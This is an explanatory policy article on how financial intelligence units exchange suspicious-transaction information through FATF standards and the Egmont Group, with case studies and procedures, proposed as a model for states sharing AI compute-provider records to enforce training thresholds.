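# Financial intelligence sharing between states as a model for exchanging compute records

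## Suspicious-transaction reports, financial intelligence units and AI compute records

Financial intelligence sharing is the exchange between governments of information about suspected money laundering and terrorist financing. Money laundering means disguising where criminal proceeds came from so that their owner can spend them. Launderers often move money across a border because an investigator's powers usually stop there. More than 180 countries and territories run a financial intelligence unit (FIU), a national office that receives reports of suspicious transactions from banks and other businesses, analyses them, and passes the results to investigators at home and to FIUs abroad.

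Since about 2023, people working on AI policy have looked at this system, which has run for three decades, as a possible model for tracking who is training very large AI models. Training takes computing power, or compute, and much of it comes from companies that rent out specialised chips. These compute providers keep compute records, which show who their customers are and how they use the chips. Governments have no network for sharing this information. The idea is that if they collected reports on the largest customers and exchanged them as FIUs exchange financial reports, a developer could not avoid notice simply by renting chips in another country.

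### One payment, followed across a border

The financial chain starts when a customer opens an account and the bank carries out a know-your-customer (KYC) check. The bank verifies who the customer is and, if the customer is a company, which people own or control it. It can then compare later payments with this information. If a small online shop suddenly sends large sums abroad, for example, a bank employee may suspect money laundering and file a suspicious transaction report with the national financial intelligence unit (FIU). The report records a suspicion, not proof, and is based on limited information because a bank sees little beyond its own accounts.

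The FIU's job is to widen that view. CFATF's *Recommendation 29*, a Caribbean regional body's copy of the international standard on FIUs, calls for each country to have one national centre that can request more information from the reporting business and has timely access to financial, administrative and police records. Of the 139 FIUs that answered a 2025 survey in the *Annual Report 2024–2025* of the Egmont Group, the FIUs' association, 102 were administrative offices separate from police and prosecutors. The rest sit within a police force or the judiciary, or combine these types.

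A case from India in the same annual report includes all the steps. An online currency broker, identified only as "M/s ABC", took money from Indian investors without registering with any Indian financial regulator. Investors' payments went first to the bank accounts of shell companies posing as online shops. Former bankers had coached these companies' nominal directors on how to answer banks' KYC questions. The money then passed through further accounts, and some of it left the country under fabricated invoices for imported services.

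Banks still noticed, and filed reports citing irregular KYC files, large remittances and complaints of cybercrime, among other grounds. No single bank could have seen the whole scheme. India's FIU grouped the reports by topic, combined them with reports on cash and wire transfers, traced the flow of funds across many accounts, and sent its analysis to the agency that investigates money laundering.

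A bank in India can generally see where it has sent a payment, but the records showing who really owns the receiving account and where the money went next are held in another country. The broker's network covered eight countries, so India's FIU sent requests over the Egmont Secure Web, the encrypted network that FIUs use to communicate. Seven foreign FIUs replied, and their answers helped to identify the people who ended up with the money. Investigators then immobilised assets worth about $194 million, roughly a quarter of it abroad.

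India's FIU entered this case for an annual prize that rewards successful exchanges, so it shows the system working well. The winning entry, from the Philippines, began differently, with a police raid in March 2024 that freed 630 people from a compound housing an online gaming company. After the raid, the Philippine FIU examined banks' KYC files and transaction reports on the town's mayor and the mayor's businesses, and asked FIUs abroad for information on the mayor's foreign partners. A European FIU replied that one of the partners had acquired assets of about €2.6 million in its jurisdiction. FIU intelligence can guide an investigation, but seizing property requires a slower legal request, so the Philippine side asked for the assets to be seized through mutual legal assistance, the formal channel between states' legal authorities.

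In the Philippine case, much of the information the banks held had been in their files for years and became valuable after something had gone wrong. A compute record might likewise become valuable after an incident, even if no one had found the customer suspicious when the record was made.

### FATF sets the standards, Egmont runs the exchange

Two international bodies support this system, and outsiders often confuse them. Leaders at the G7 summit in Paris created the first, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), in July 1989 to deal with drug money. According to FATF's *Financial Action Task Force 30 Years* (2019), some countries had laws against money laundering but many did not, so criminal proceeds vanished into the financial system once they crossed a border. FATF began with 16 members. Within a year it agreed on 40 Recommendations for countries' laws and procedures, and in 1991 it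 began monitoring whether its own members followed them. It expanded its remit to terrorist financing after the attacks of September 2001 and to the financing of weapons of mass destruction in 2012.

The Recommendations become law only when a country writes them into its own legislation, and each country can adapt them to its circumstances. FATF (2012) has amended the current set many times, most recently in June 2026. Over 200 jurisdictions have committed to the Recommendations. The main pressure to keep that commitment comes from mutual evaluation, a peer review of a country's laws and how well they work, and from public lists of countries that fall short. FATF describes itself as a standard-setting and assessment body, and states that it does not investigate cases and cannot seize funds.

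The Egmont Group is an association of financial intelligence units (FIUs). According to *Egmont Group*, a page by the Belgian unit, CTIF-CFI, it is named after the palace in Brussels where the units first met on 9 June 1995, on the joint initiative of the Belgian and American units. Thirteen FIUs became founding members, and there were 182 members by the 2024–2025 report. The group launched its secure network in 1997 and sets the rules under which members exchange information. It leaves investigations to national authorities and calls itself the "operational arm" of the anti-money-laundering system.

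FATF can fault a country for having a weak FIU, while Egmont gives a working FIU other FIUs to exchange information with. The Egmont Group's *Financial Intelligence Units* explains that FATF, in its note on Recommendation 29, tells FIUs to apply for Egmont membership. FATF had agreed its standards and begun to check on its members before the FIUs formed Egmont, and by then the FIUs already had reports to exchange.

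### Why a training limit would raise questions about foreign customers

A training run creates an AI model from a large amount of data. Software repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its outputs fit the data better. The size of a run is the total number of arithmetic steps it takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for new AI institutions, puts the thresholds in national rules at around 10²⁶ FLOP.

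A single AI chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would need 10¹¹ seconds, or more than 3,000 years, to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations. Twenty thousand such chips would take about two months, and longer in practice because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes data centres with tens of thousands of AI chips. Such data centres are expensive to build, and larger ones cost less per chip, so many developers rent computing capacity.

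Some leading AI firms run their own data centres or have exclusive partnerships with the biggest cloud companies. A scheme that covered only arm's-length rentals would miss these firms, so Heim and colleagues also count a firm's in-house supply as compute provision.

If a group of states agreed to a ceiling on training, or agreed that anyone training above a certain size must notify a government first, each state could question the providers on its own soil. It would still know nothing about a domestic company that rented chips abroad, and it might know little more about a foreign customer than the name on an invoice. To apply the rule, a government would need to know who the customer was, who controlled it, how much compute it had used, and whether it had also rented elsewhere.

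That last point is the hardest. If the ceiling is 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer with subsidiaries in three countries could have each one rent 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP from a local provider. No provider or government would see a customer above the ceiling, yet the total would be 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Banks call this structuring. When the United States required them to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers split their money across days and accounts, which the country eventually made a crime. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, expect developers who want to avoid attention to break large projects into pieces below the threshold in a similar way. A training run is harder to split than a sum of cash, because chips working on one model must keep exchanging results. But a developer could run one stage in one country,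 copy the partly trained model to another, and continue there.

### The counterparts, and where they match badly

The comparison pairs each part of the financial system with a real or imagined part on the compute side.

| Role | Finance (exists) | Compute (mostly proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Business that knows the customer | Bank | Compute provider (exists) |
| What it sends to its government | Suspicious transaction report | Compute report: information on a large customer, drawn from compute records |
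| National office that receives, analyses and exchanges | FIU | Compute reporting office (hypothetical) |
| Body that sets and reviews standards | FATF | None |
| Association that runs the exchange | Egmont Group | None |

The comparison in the top row is the strongest. A compute provider already has a contract with its customer and bills for chips by the hour. Egan and Heim point out that chip-hours convert into a total number of operations, so the provider can measure how much compute a customer uses without reading the customer's code or data.

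The comparison in the second row is weak because a bank files a suspicious transaction report when something seems wrong, while a compute provider would mostly file because a number had passed a threshold, and renting a great many chips is ordinary business. The closer equivalent in finance is the threshold report, which a business files whenever a transaction exceeds a fixed amount, suspicious or not. FIUs receive far more of these, almost forty for every report of suspicion in Egmont's figures for 2024. Threshold reports are simpler to file, since nobody has to judge a customer's motives, but the FIU then has to work out which ones matter. There would at least be few compute reports to sort through, since Egan and Heim expected their threshold to catch only a handful of models in 2023.

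*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of technical means for enforcing compute rules, finds that international proposals are still at the conceptual or early negotiation stage. There is no agreed standard for a compute reporting office and no body to check compliance.

### Who drew the comparison

Calls to "do for AI what we did for banks" often combine two different suggestions, one of which concerns companies. Microsoft called for KYC checks on the customers of powerful AI infrastructure, and Egan and Heim developed the idea into a detailed proposal for the United States. Their scheme mainly gives American providers duties towards the American government, though they want other countries to align with it and name FATF and the Egmont Group as international support for the banks' version. They also draw a warning from the Bank Secrecy Act, whose reporting rules American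 regulators did not enforce from 1972 to 1985. Banks largely ignored the rules until the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Heim and colleagues later cited the anti-money-laundering standards as a precedent for using private firms as regulatory intermediaries. They argued that compute oversight would succeed only if many countries adopted it, since AI work could otherwise move to wherever the rules were loosest.

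The other suggestion is about states. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) lists FATF, alongside the UN agencies for telecommunications and civil aviation, as a precedent for a body that would set AI standards and help countries meet them, and adds that such a body might have to monitor compliance. Shankar, in *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7*, recommends FATF as a model for the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 launched in 2023 to agree principles for advanced AI. Shankar notes that FATF also began in the G7 and now includes China and Saudi Arabia, and also proposes cooperation among FIUs as a model for national AI safety institutes. However, those institutes would focus on whether developers build and release AI systems safely, which is a different task from receiving reports about who rented how many chips.

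The layer between the two, where one national office asks another about a customer, gets much less attention in these proposals, although the Indian case relied on it. A rival approach would bypass this layer by creating an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with its own inspectors to examine data centres, whereas an FIU-style network passes along what private companies have reported.

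Shankar likes the model but doubts that all of it would work for AI. A country on FATF's grey list, its public list of countries under increased monitoring, risks losing foreign money. The closest equivalent in AI would be a threat to cut off a country's access to advanced systems or cloud computing, and Shankar thinks the G7 would first need to agree on a good deal of AI policy. Finance also had the advantage that few governments openly defend money laundering, whereas many want their own companies to train larger models. Which parts of the financial system would carry over to compute, and which depend on conditions that AI lacks?

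## How one country's unit obtains information from another

FIUs exchange information across borders by a written procedure, most of which is in the Egmont Group's *Principles for Information Exchange between Financial Intelligence Units* (2025). The heads of member FIUs adopted the Principles in 2013, revised them heavily in July 2025, and treat them as binding on every member. The Egmont Group's *Operational Guidance for FIU Activities and the Exchange of Information* (2013), last revised in 2024, adds optional advice and sample forms.

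In a hypothetical case, a bank in Chile reports a small furniture importer that has sent €400,000 to a company in Portugal within a few weeks, with no sign that it received any furniture. Chile's FIU can look up the importer but can't see who owns the Portuguese company or where the money went next, so it writes to Portugal's FIU.

### Asking a specific question

The Chilean analyst has to give information before getting any. Principles 20 and 24 call for a description of the case, its link with Portugal, the reason for asking and, as far as possible, how Chile's FIU will use the answer. The sample form in the Egmont Group's guidance has spaces for names, aliases, dates of birth, passport numbers and bank accounts, and for details of the suspected offence, any court proceedings and the other countries involved. If the Chilean police want the answer, the analyst should name them and explain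 how they will use it. Egmont recommends that police forces send such questions through their own country's FIU, because the channel between FIUs protects the underlying reports best.

The request also has to be narrow. Principle 20 requires an FIU to ask only for what is necessary and proportionate, and to explain why it needs records that go back a long way. A request for everything Portugal holds on Chilean customers would break this rule. The analyst also cannot copy the request to every FIU in the world, because Principle 25 requires an FIU that writes to several others at once to explain what connects those countries to the case.

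Principle 25 discourages units from sending a request to every country that might have relevant information. This spares busy offices many speculative questions, but the same rule would be awkward for compute. A government that suspected a developer of splitting its chip rentals between countries would often not know which countries to ask, so it would naturally want to ask all of them.

An analyst who needs a quick answer can mark the request as urgent and give reasons. The Egmont Group tells members to do this only when timing is critical, and not when the police have already asked for the same information through another channel.

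The request then travels over the Egmont Secure Web or another network that is at least as secure. FIUs in the European Union use FIU.net, which dates from 2002. Couvée's *EU Upgrades Financial-Intelligence Sharing Portal* reports that it links the 27 member states with Norway and the EU police agency Europol. Only authorised staff may use these networks, and Egmont advises FIUs to check for messages every day. The connection lets analysts in Chile and Portugal message each other, but it does not let Chile's FIU search Portugal's files.

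### The search and the reply

Portugal's FIU searches on the other unit's behalf instead. Under Principle 18, an FIU should be able to query domestic sources for a foreign one and send back everything it could obtain for its own cases, subject to any restrictions either side imposes. In the invented case, the Portuguese analyst might look for earlier suspicious transaction reports on the company, find its shareholders in the company register, and check property and police records. Egmont's guidance lists many other possible sources, including tax declarations, border crossings and vehicle registers.

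Some of the answer may be available only from the company's bank. Asking the bank reveals that somebody is interested in its customer, and a careless employee could warn the company. A request should therefore state whether the receiving FIU may show it to anyone else. The Egmont Group also encourages the two FIUs to talk before either approaches a bank or another outside business, so that the approach does not spoil the inquiry.

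Under Principle 18, a foreign FIU can get no more than the domestic one can. If Portugal had no register of company owners, for example, its FIU could not search one for Chile. This limit matters in practice, since a 2026 study of 20 countries by Transparency International, the anti-corruption organisation, found gaps in FIUs' data access and powers. FIUs can still cooperate without having identical records, because Egmont's guidance treats cooperation as reciprocal as long as each side uses the powers it has at home. A compute reporting office would face the same limit, and could not identify a customer whom the local provider had never identified.

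Portugal's FIU should acknowledge the request when it arrives. The Egmont Group encourages it to send at least an interim, partial or negative answer within 30 business days. The older guidance suggests a response within one month if possible, and allows more time for searches of outside databases. These are targets, and the word "encouraged" allows an office with too few analysts to take longer. If a request is urgent, the FIU should make its best efforts to answer by the date the requesting unit asked for.

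Thirty business days is about six weeks, long enough for stolen money to move through several more accounts. With compute, even an interim answer might arrive after most of a two-month training run was over. A compute network would need a faster procedure for runs already in progress, or its members would have to request information before training began.

The exchange can continue after the reply. The Portuguese FIU can ask whether its information was useful, and Chile's should answer whenever possible. Egmont also suggests that FIUs keep track of old requests. If Portugal's FIU received a new report on the furniture company a year later, it could then pass the report on to Chile.

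### Permission to pass the answer on

Suppose the reply names the importer's brother-in-law as the owner of the Portuguese company. Chile's FIU would like to tell the police, but under Principle 38 it needs Portugal's authorisation before it gives the information to another authority or uses it for a new purpose, including in an investigation or a prosecution. FIUs call this authorisation prior consent.

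The Egmont Group tells FIUs to grant consent promptly and as widely as possible, because their answers could be useless without it. An FIU may refuse if the proposed use falls outside its anti-money-laundering law or could harm a criminal investigation. It may also refuse if passing the information on would be clearly disproportionate to the legitimate interests of a person or of its own state, or would conflict with fundamental principles of its national law. It must refuse explicitly and explain why. Under wording that members adopted in 2022, silence counts as consent for the authorities named in the request, so an analyst who lists the police in the first message can avoid a second round of correspondence.

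The restriction still applies once the reply is in a Chilean database. Chile's FIU must protect the information at least as well as it protects similar information from Chilean banks. In some countries the police can search the FIU's database directly, and a paragraph added in 2025 requires FIUs there to store foreign information so that people can open it only as the sender has agreed. If an FIU ignores these limits, others may stop answering its requests.

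Consent would probably matter even more for compute records. Records of how many chips a company has rented, and when, could help a competitor estimate the company's plans. A government might be willing to send these records abroad to be checked against a training limit, but only if the receiving government could not pass them to a ministry that supports the competitor.

### Information that nobody asked for

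FIUs can also send information without being asked. If a Portuguese bank had reported the furniture company first, Portugal's FIU might have noticed the payments from Chile and written to Chile's FIU. Principle 26 encourages such spontaneous disclosures. The receiving FIU does not have to reply, but it should try to give feedback if the information leads to a successful investigation or prosecution.

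The sample cover letter in the Egmont Group's guidance requires the receiver to keep the information confidential, use it only for the stated purpose and get written permission before passing it on. A request imposes much the same conditions.

Chile's FIU can ask only about things it already partly knows. A spontaneous disclosure can alert it to others, because Portugal's FIU can see from its own report that Chile is involved. But this depends on an analyst in Lisbon recognising that the report matters to Chile and finding time to write about it, perhaps with many Portuguese cases waiting.

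A compute reporting office could make similar disclosures with less guesswork. If a provider reported a very large foreign customer, the office could notify the customer's home government without deciding whether anything looked suspicious. But it would have to know where the customer was really based, which is harder when the contract is with a subsidiary.

### Why an FIU has to answer

Two FATF Recommendations support these exchanges. Recommendation 29 covers the FIU itself and the information it must be able to obtain. Recommendation 40 covers international cooperation outside formal legal channels such as extradition, including exchanges between FIUs. Members of the Egmont Group accept both when they join. Under the group's Principle 27, an FIU should have the power to share with other FIUs any information that Recommendation 29 requires it to be able to obtain. It should also be able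 to share anything else it can obtain at home, subject to reciprocity.

Portugal's FIU needs authority under Portuguese or EU law to send a customer's bank details to Chile, and Egmont's Principles don't provide it. Egmont calls the Principles binding, while the *Final Report Draft Implementing Technical Standards* (2026) from the EU's new Authority for Anti-Money Laundering (AMLA) calls them non-binding. The two descriptions are compatible because Egmont can require members to follow the Principles as a condition of membership, but a court would look to the law.

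Some countries' laws also require a memorandum of understanding, a written agreement between two FIUs on how they will exchange information. Egmont prefers that FIUs do without one, partly because its 182 members form 16,471 possible pairs, and negotiating an agreement for every pair would take a very long time. Where the law requires a memorandum, Egmont asks FIUs to sign it before they need each other's help, and asks partners who have no such law to cooperate. Egmont supplies a model text, and FIUs signed 47 memoranda at its 2025 meeting in Luxembourg.

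The Egmont Group also limits the reasons an FIU may give for turning down a request. Following FATF's note on Recommendation 40, it rules out refusal on the grounds that:

- the request also involves tax;
- the law obliges banks to keep their customers' affairs secret, unless legal privilege protects the information;
- an investigation is under way in the country that receives the request, unless helping would impede it;
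- the FIU that asks is a different kind of body, such as a police unit writing to an administrative office.

The rule that an FIU cannot refuse a request on grounds of secrecy is important because banks in many countries owe their customers confidentiality. An FIU that could cite this duty would hardly ever have to answer. A compute agreement would need an equivalent rule, since cloud contracts commonly promise confidentiality too and some customers would say that their use of chips is a trade secret.

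An FIU may still refuse a request if the requesting unit cannot protect the information, does not reciprocate, or repeatedly gives poor help. It must justify each refusal.

Countries do not always follow the list in practice. In an Egmont project on the financing of the Islamic State group, national laws barred several FIUs from sharing information while an investigation or a formal legal request was in progress. The Egmont Group objects that this blocks the exchange when it could be most useful, because investigators are already looking at the person concerned. Under its guidance, an FIU facing such an obstacle can encourage the authorities in both countries to contact each other directly.

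### Intelligence is not evidence

By now Chile's FIU may know who owns the Portuguese company and that the company has bought an apartment in Lisbon. But a prosecutor cannot expect to win a conviction with the reply, because it is one office's account of records that the court has not seen, and part of it may rest on a bank employee's suspicion. The defence would want the original bank statements and a chance to challenge them. Producing the reply in court could also reveal that the bank had reported its customer.

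The Egmont Group defines financial intelligence as information about suspect transactions, collected and analysed so that others can act on it. It can justify opening an investigation and help investigators decide where to look. The sample cover letter for disclosures states that the report is "for intelligence purposes only".

To get evidence, Chile would normally use mutual legal assistance, the formal channel through which the Philippine authorities requested the seizure of assets in Europe. A Chilean prosecutor or court asks the Portuguese authorities for the bank's records, and they obtain them by a procedure that Portuguese law recognises. This is slower, but the intelligence makes it much easier, because the prosecutor can name the bank, the account and the dates. The Egmont Group's *Effective informal operational and strategic information exchange* (2025), a brochure for FIUs, describes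 their exchanges as "pre-investigative" and stresses the chance to act before the assets disappear. The group's *International cooperation is central to effective financial intelligence*, an account of a panel at AMLA's first conference, says that the most effective systems use both channels.

FIUs can sometimes stop money from moving while the formal request is processed. Of the 139 that answered the Egmont Group's 2025 survey, 97 could postpone or suspend a transaction and 58 could freeze funds or other assets, but only 18 could seize funds. Egmont advises FIUs to find out what a partner can do before asking it to act.

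In practice, the line between intelligence and evidence is less clear. FIUs in the EU interpret the terms for permitted uses differently. AMLA gives this as one reason their consent practices vary, and its draft rules define both "intelligence" and "investigative" purposes. In September 2024 Egmont held a webinar with the International Association of Prosecutors on how to turn intelligence into evidence.

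A compute network would need both channels if states wanted to punish anyone. A message from a foreign compute reporting office might be enough for a regulator to question a developer or look more closely at its compute rentals. To fine the developer, the regulator would probably need the provider's original records, obtained in a way its own courts accept.

### A thousand reports for every request

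According to the Egmont Group's annual report, member financial intelligence units received 22,601,956 reports of suspicious activity in 2024. They sent one another 22,625 requests for information, about one for every thousand reports. They also sent 106,736 spontaneous disclosures (information shared without a request), nearly five times the number of requests.

The 0.1% compares the number of requests with the number of reports. It is not the share of reports that crossed a border, since an FIU may draw on many reports to answer one request, or on none. The totals cover only the 139 of 182 members that answered the survey. A single request can name more than 50 people or companies, but even if every request had named 50, they would have covered only about 1.1 million names, or one for every 20 reports. The number of disclosures overstates exchange between FIUs because it includes disclosures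 to other foreign authorities.

Requests show little sign of growth either. Money Laundering Bulletin's *Global exchange* reports 22,538 exchanges for 2017, when Egmont had fewer members. If the two totals count the same thing, which they may not, the number of exchanges has barely changed in seven years.

The FIUs that answered the survey averaged about 163 requests each in 2024, or three a week, which is few enough for an analyst to read each one and decide what to send. The uncertainties in the data are large, but not large enough to change the basic finding that states exchange selected answers and keep their databases at home.

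A government could join a similar network for compute records without giving foreign officials a list of everyone who rents chips on its territory, which few governments would agree to do. But without such lists, it would be hard to catch a developer that split its rentals between countries, since no office would know the total until one of them requested the relevant records from another or volunteered its own.

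### The 2026 plans for more systematic exchange

FIUs have a similar problem, and some want to rely less on an analyst noticing a connection. The Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime's *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026) collects the findings of an October summit in Vilnius. It lists as one of the system's main failings that FIUs receive reports they cannot match across borders.

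The most concrete changes are in the European Union, where the law already requires an FIU to forward a report that concerns another member state. AMLA's draft rules separate two cases. In the simpler one, which AMLA calls a cross-border report, a Lithuanian payment company might serve a customer in France over the internet. The company reports its suspicion to Lithuania's FIU because it is based there, although everything suspicious happened in France. Before analysing the report, Lithuania's FIU would send all of it to France's FIU, which could use it under French law without asking for consent.

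Other reports concern the country that receives them but also have a link to a second country. If such a report met set criteria, the FIU would send the second country's FIU a "cross-border dissemination", a small set of key data about the main people or companies involved. It would not expect a reply, but the other FIU could then ask for more information.

In July 2026 AMLA opened a consultation on the criteria for deciding which reports to forward (AMLA, 2026). The criteria use structured data, so FIU.net could apply them automatically, with less need for an analyst to judge each case. AMLA expects this to reduce both over-sharing and under-sharing. The consultation ran until 6 October, according to International Adviser's *AMLA consults on new rules for cross-border information exchanges* (2026).

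A companion set of draft rules covers the format of messages. FIUs in the EU now often attach documents in whatever form they like and in varying detail, so recipients have to write back to ask for what is missing. The draft provides common templates with mandatory fields for requests, replies and disclosures. General consent, which lets the receiving FIU pass information to the competent authorities in its country, would be ticked by default. An FIU that did not want its information to go beyond the receiving FIU would have to say so on the form and, where possible, give reasons.

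AMLA considered making the restrictive option the default and accepted that this would be more secure, but decided against it. EU law already requires FIUs to grant consent as widely as possible, so most of them would have to change the setting most of the time. The European Commission has to adopt the rules before they take effect. FIUs would then have until 10 July 2028 to adapt their systems to send everything through the new fields in FIU.net.

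The cross-border report may be the most useful feature to copy for compute records. A cloud company in one country often rents chips to a customer in another, much as the Lithuanian payment company serves a customer in France. Under a similar rule, the cloud company would report to its own government, which would automatically forward the report to the customer's government. Neither government would have to suspect anything or know in advance which country to ask.

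Outside Europe the plans are less definite. The Egmont Group has been developing an automated matching system for its secure network. The group now has 186 members and is preparing a new strategic plan that could require them to exchange information more systematically, according to Money Laundering Bulletin's *Egmont Group looks ahead to more systematic information exchange*. However, the Egmont Group's account of the AMLA conference describes a growing recognition that quality and practical effect matter more than volume.

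Egmont would also find it harder than the EU to make forwarding compulsory. The EU can pass a law that applies in 27 countries. Egmont's Principles change only when the heads of its member FIUs reach consensus, and many of those FIUs would then need new powers from their own parliaments.

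## Trust, reciprocity and suspension in the Egmont Group

The Egmont Group has no court that could order Portugal's FIU to answer Chile's. If Portugal's FIU sends a customer's bank details to Chile's, it cannot take them back and depends on the people there to keep them safe. Principle 9 of the Egmont Group's Principles for exchange describes mutual trust as the foundation of cooperation, and Principle 10 requires arrangements to leave room for case-by-case solutions. Other Principles give an FIU some protection against a partner that proves untrustworthy.

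### Help in return for help

Under Principle 13, FIUs are to exchange information freely, on the basis of reciprocity. This means that an FIU gives a partner the help it would expect from that partner, and may stop helping a partner that gives nothing back.

Reciprocity is a condition only for information that an FIU can obtain beyond the minimum in FATF's standards. Suppose Portugal's FIU could look up border crossings, which FATF did not require, and Chile's FIU had the same access but never used it for foreign partners. Portugal's FIU could then withhold its border records from Chile's while still naming the owner of the furniture company. If Chile's FIU went on to ignore most requests, Principle 33 would let Portugal's refuse all cooperation with it.

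The threat that a partner will stop answering requests has some force because the same offices deal with each other for years. An analyst in Lisbon who delays a Chilean request may need Chile's help next spring. The threat is weaker when requests run mostly one way. A country whose banks hold many foreign-owned accounts will probably receive far more requests than it sends, and it loses little if a small partner stops answering.

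Exchanges of compute records would probably be more uneven than exchanges of banking records, since a handful of countries host most of the largest AI data centres. A country without one would have no compute reports to offer in return, but it might have other information the host country needs. For example, the provider in the host country knows how many chips a foreign subsidiary has rented, while the customer's home government is better placed to find out who controls the parent company. A compute agreement could define reciprocity broadly enough to count such information.

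Principle 39 requires an FIU to protect foreign information as well as it protects domestic information. This would give a partner little protection if domestic reports in the receiving country regularly leaked, so other Principles set requirements that do not depend on local practice. FIUs need rules on storing and deleting information, staff with the necessary security clearance, and limits on who can enter their offices and computer systems. Egmont added encryption and authentication to these requirements in July 2025.

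A Portuguese analyst can't check a foreign financial intelligence unit (FIU) from Lisbon, but the Egmont Group does some of the checking when an FIU applies to join. According to the group's guide to applications, sponsors visit the applicant's office, go through a questionnaire about its laws and operations, and write a report that must reach a clear conclusion. The applicant must also commit in writing to the group's charter.

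### Independence from one's own government

Officials in the receiving state may try to misuse shared information. A minister may want to know what a political rival keeps in a foreign account, or a prosecutor may want files that another country supplied for a different case. Egmont therefore expects an FIU to decide for itself what to analyse and whom to tell, without undue influence from politicians, other parts of government or industry.

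An FIU can belong to a ministry or a police force, as many do, and still be independent if nobody outside the FIU can direct its work or take its files. In July 2025, the heads of the member FIUs agreed to move independence from internal guidance into the core requirements for every member (Egmont Group, *2025 Egmont Plenary, Luxembourg*, 2025). The charter, which the Egmont Group revised in November 2025, lists 18 requirements for an independent FIU (Egmont Group, 2025).

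The change came late. Egmont had been suspending FIUs over interference by their own governments since at least 2017.

### The people behind the exchange

No rule can tell an analyst how much effort to put into a particular reply. Lagerwaard and de Goede's *In trust we share* (2023) draws on interviews with FIU staff and observation of their work to examine how they make such decisions. It finds that they rely on "circuits of trust", informal relationships that make them willing to share.

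On their account, trust matters so much because the information moves through a legal grey zone. Countries have different laws on privacy, data handling and human rights, and agreements between FIUs do not remove these differences. Lagerwaard's doctoral thesis, *Following illicit finance across distance and difference* (2023), concludes that FIUs manage to share anyway because international agreements are fairly informal and FIUs have considerable freedom in how they operate. If that is right, stricter law would not automatically lead to more sharing, and might remove some of the discretion that analysts now use to help each other.

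The same relationships can leave an FIU out. Lagerwaard and de Goede describe unspoken ideas about who is trustworthy, which lead practitioners to include some partners and exclude others. Egmont's Principles apply equally to all members, but an FIU with few personal contacts or a poor reputation may get answers with little detail. It would have trouble proving unequal treatment, because a short reply does not necessarily break any rule.

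Few outsiders have watched FIUs exchange information, so the research is valuable. However, Lagerwaard spoke mainly with staff in the Netherlands and elsewhere in Europe, according to a University of Amsterdam summary. European FIUs share EU rules and meet in an expert group. An analyst at a newer member in Africa or Asia might describe the network differently. Interviews also do not measure how much more information FIUs send to partners they trust.

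Egmont clearly thinks personal contact helps. About 600 delegates attended its 2025 plenary in Luxembourg and more than 400 attended the 2026 plenary in Baku, according to the Egmont Group's *2026 Egmont Plenary, Baku, Azerbaijan Co-Chairs' Statement* (2026). It has also piloted a course in soft diplomatic skills for FIU representatives. A compute network would start without these relationships, so it might work best if its first members were countries whose officials already know each other from other work.

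### How Egmont deals with a member that breaks the rules

The heads of FIUs agreed that the Egmont Group's credibility depended on accountability, so they set up a compliance process at a plenary in Australia. The group applies the same criteria to existing members as to new ones (Egmont Group, 2015), so an FIU must keep meeting the standard after it joins.

The Egmont Group's *Egmont Support and Compliance Process* (2026) sets out the current rules. Several kinds of event can start a case, including a financial intelligence unit (FIU) getting poor results in a mutual evaluation. Reviewers examine the problem and confirm whether the FIU has broken the rules. The FIU then enters either a "support pipeline" or a "compliance pipeline" to fix the problem. Egmont closes the case if the FIU succeeds and can take further measures if it doesn't.

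A committee of members, the Membership, Support and Compliance Working Group, runs the process. The Egmont Group expects it to consider support first. The committee also re-examines FIUs that have changed significantly, to confirm they still qualify for membership. At meetings in Tanzania in 2026, it discussed action plans from two FIUs that had not met Egmont's requirements. It approved the plan with clear deliverables and timelines and expected to approve the other within weeks, according to the Egmont Group's *2026 Egmont WG RG Meetings Arusha Tanzania Chairs Statement* (2026).

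An inquiry takes time, so Egmont can cut off an FIU's access to the Egmont Secure Web before the inquiry ends if members fear that their information is already leaking.

### Nigeria, El Salvador, the Vatican and Colombia

In July 2017 Egmont suspended Nigeria's FIU and threatened to expel it. The FIU had repeatedly failed to keep other FIUs' information confidential, including details of suspicious transaction reports, and to operate independently of the government. This account comes from an article by the trade news service ACAMS moneylaundering.com, reproduced in Comsure's *Egmont Group Suspends Russia Over War in Ukraine* (2023). El Salvador's FIU lost its access in October 2018 for a similar lack of autonomy. The article mentions no leak in El Salvador, so members may have thought political control was reason enough to stop sharing.

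Both FIUs have since rejoined, and other members seem to trust them again. When Egmont chose three new members for the board of its secure network in 2025, it picked one from El Salvador's FIU and one from Nigeria's.

On 1 October 2019, Vatican gendarmes raided the offices of the Vatican's own FIU during an investigation into the purchase of a property in London, and the investigators obtained confidential intelligence. Other FIUs could no longer be sure who was reading the information they had sent, and Egmont suspended the Vatican's FIU on 13 November.

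The suspension lasted ten weeks. The FIU explained to Egmont that the raid had been exceptional and gave assurances about how it would treat information from the network. It also signed a memorandum of understanding with the Vatican's prosecutor, and the Vatican court had to guarantee proper handling of the intelligence investigators had acquired. A promise from the FIU alone would have been worth little, because the prosecutor's side had taken the material. Egmont's president lifted the suspension on 22 January 2020, according to The Catholic Herald's *Suspension revoked for Vatican's financial watchdog authority*.

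Colombia's breach came in September 2024, when President Gustavo Petro read from a confidential document on national television. The document suggested that the previous government had paid an Israeli company $11 million in cash in 2021 for Pegasus, a program for spying on mobile phones. According to ABC News' *Anti-money laundering group suspends Colombia after President Petro declassifies confidential report*, Petro said the earlier government had used the program against activists and left-wing opponents. Officials from that government denied the accusations.

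The document had come from Israel through Egmont's channel. On 23 September the Egmont Group (2024) announced that the heads of FIUs had confirmed the emergency suspension of Colombia's access to the secure web because a member's information had been disclosed without authorisation. Petro defended the speech as serving the nation's interests and called the suspension "the price of truth".

Egmont's rules on prior consent contain no exception for a president who thinks disclosure is in the public interest. Citizens have an interest in knowing whether their government bought spyware with cash, but the decision to disclose belonged to the FIU that had supplied the information. An FIU that expected foreign presidents to overrule it would send much less.

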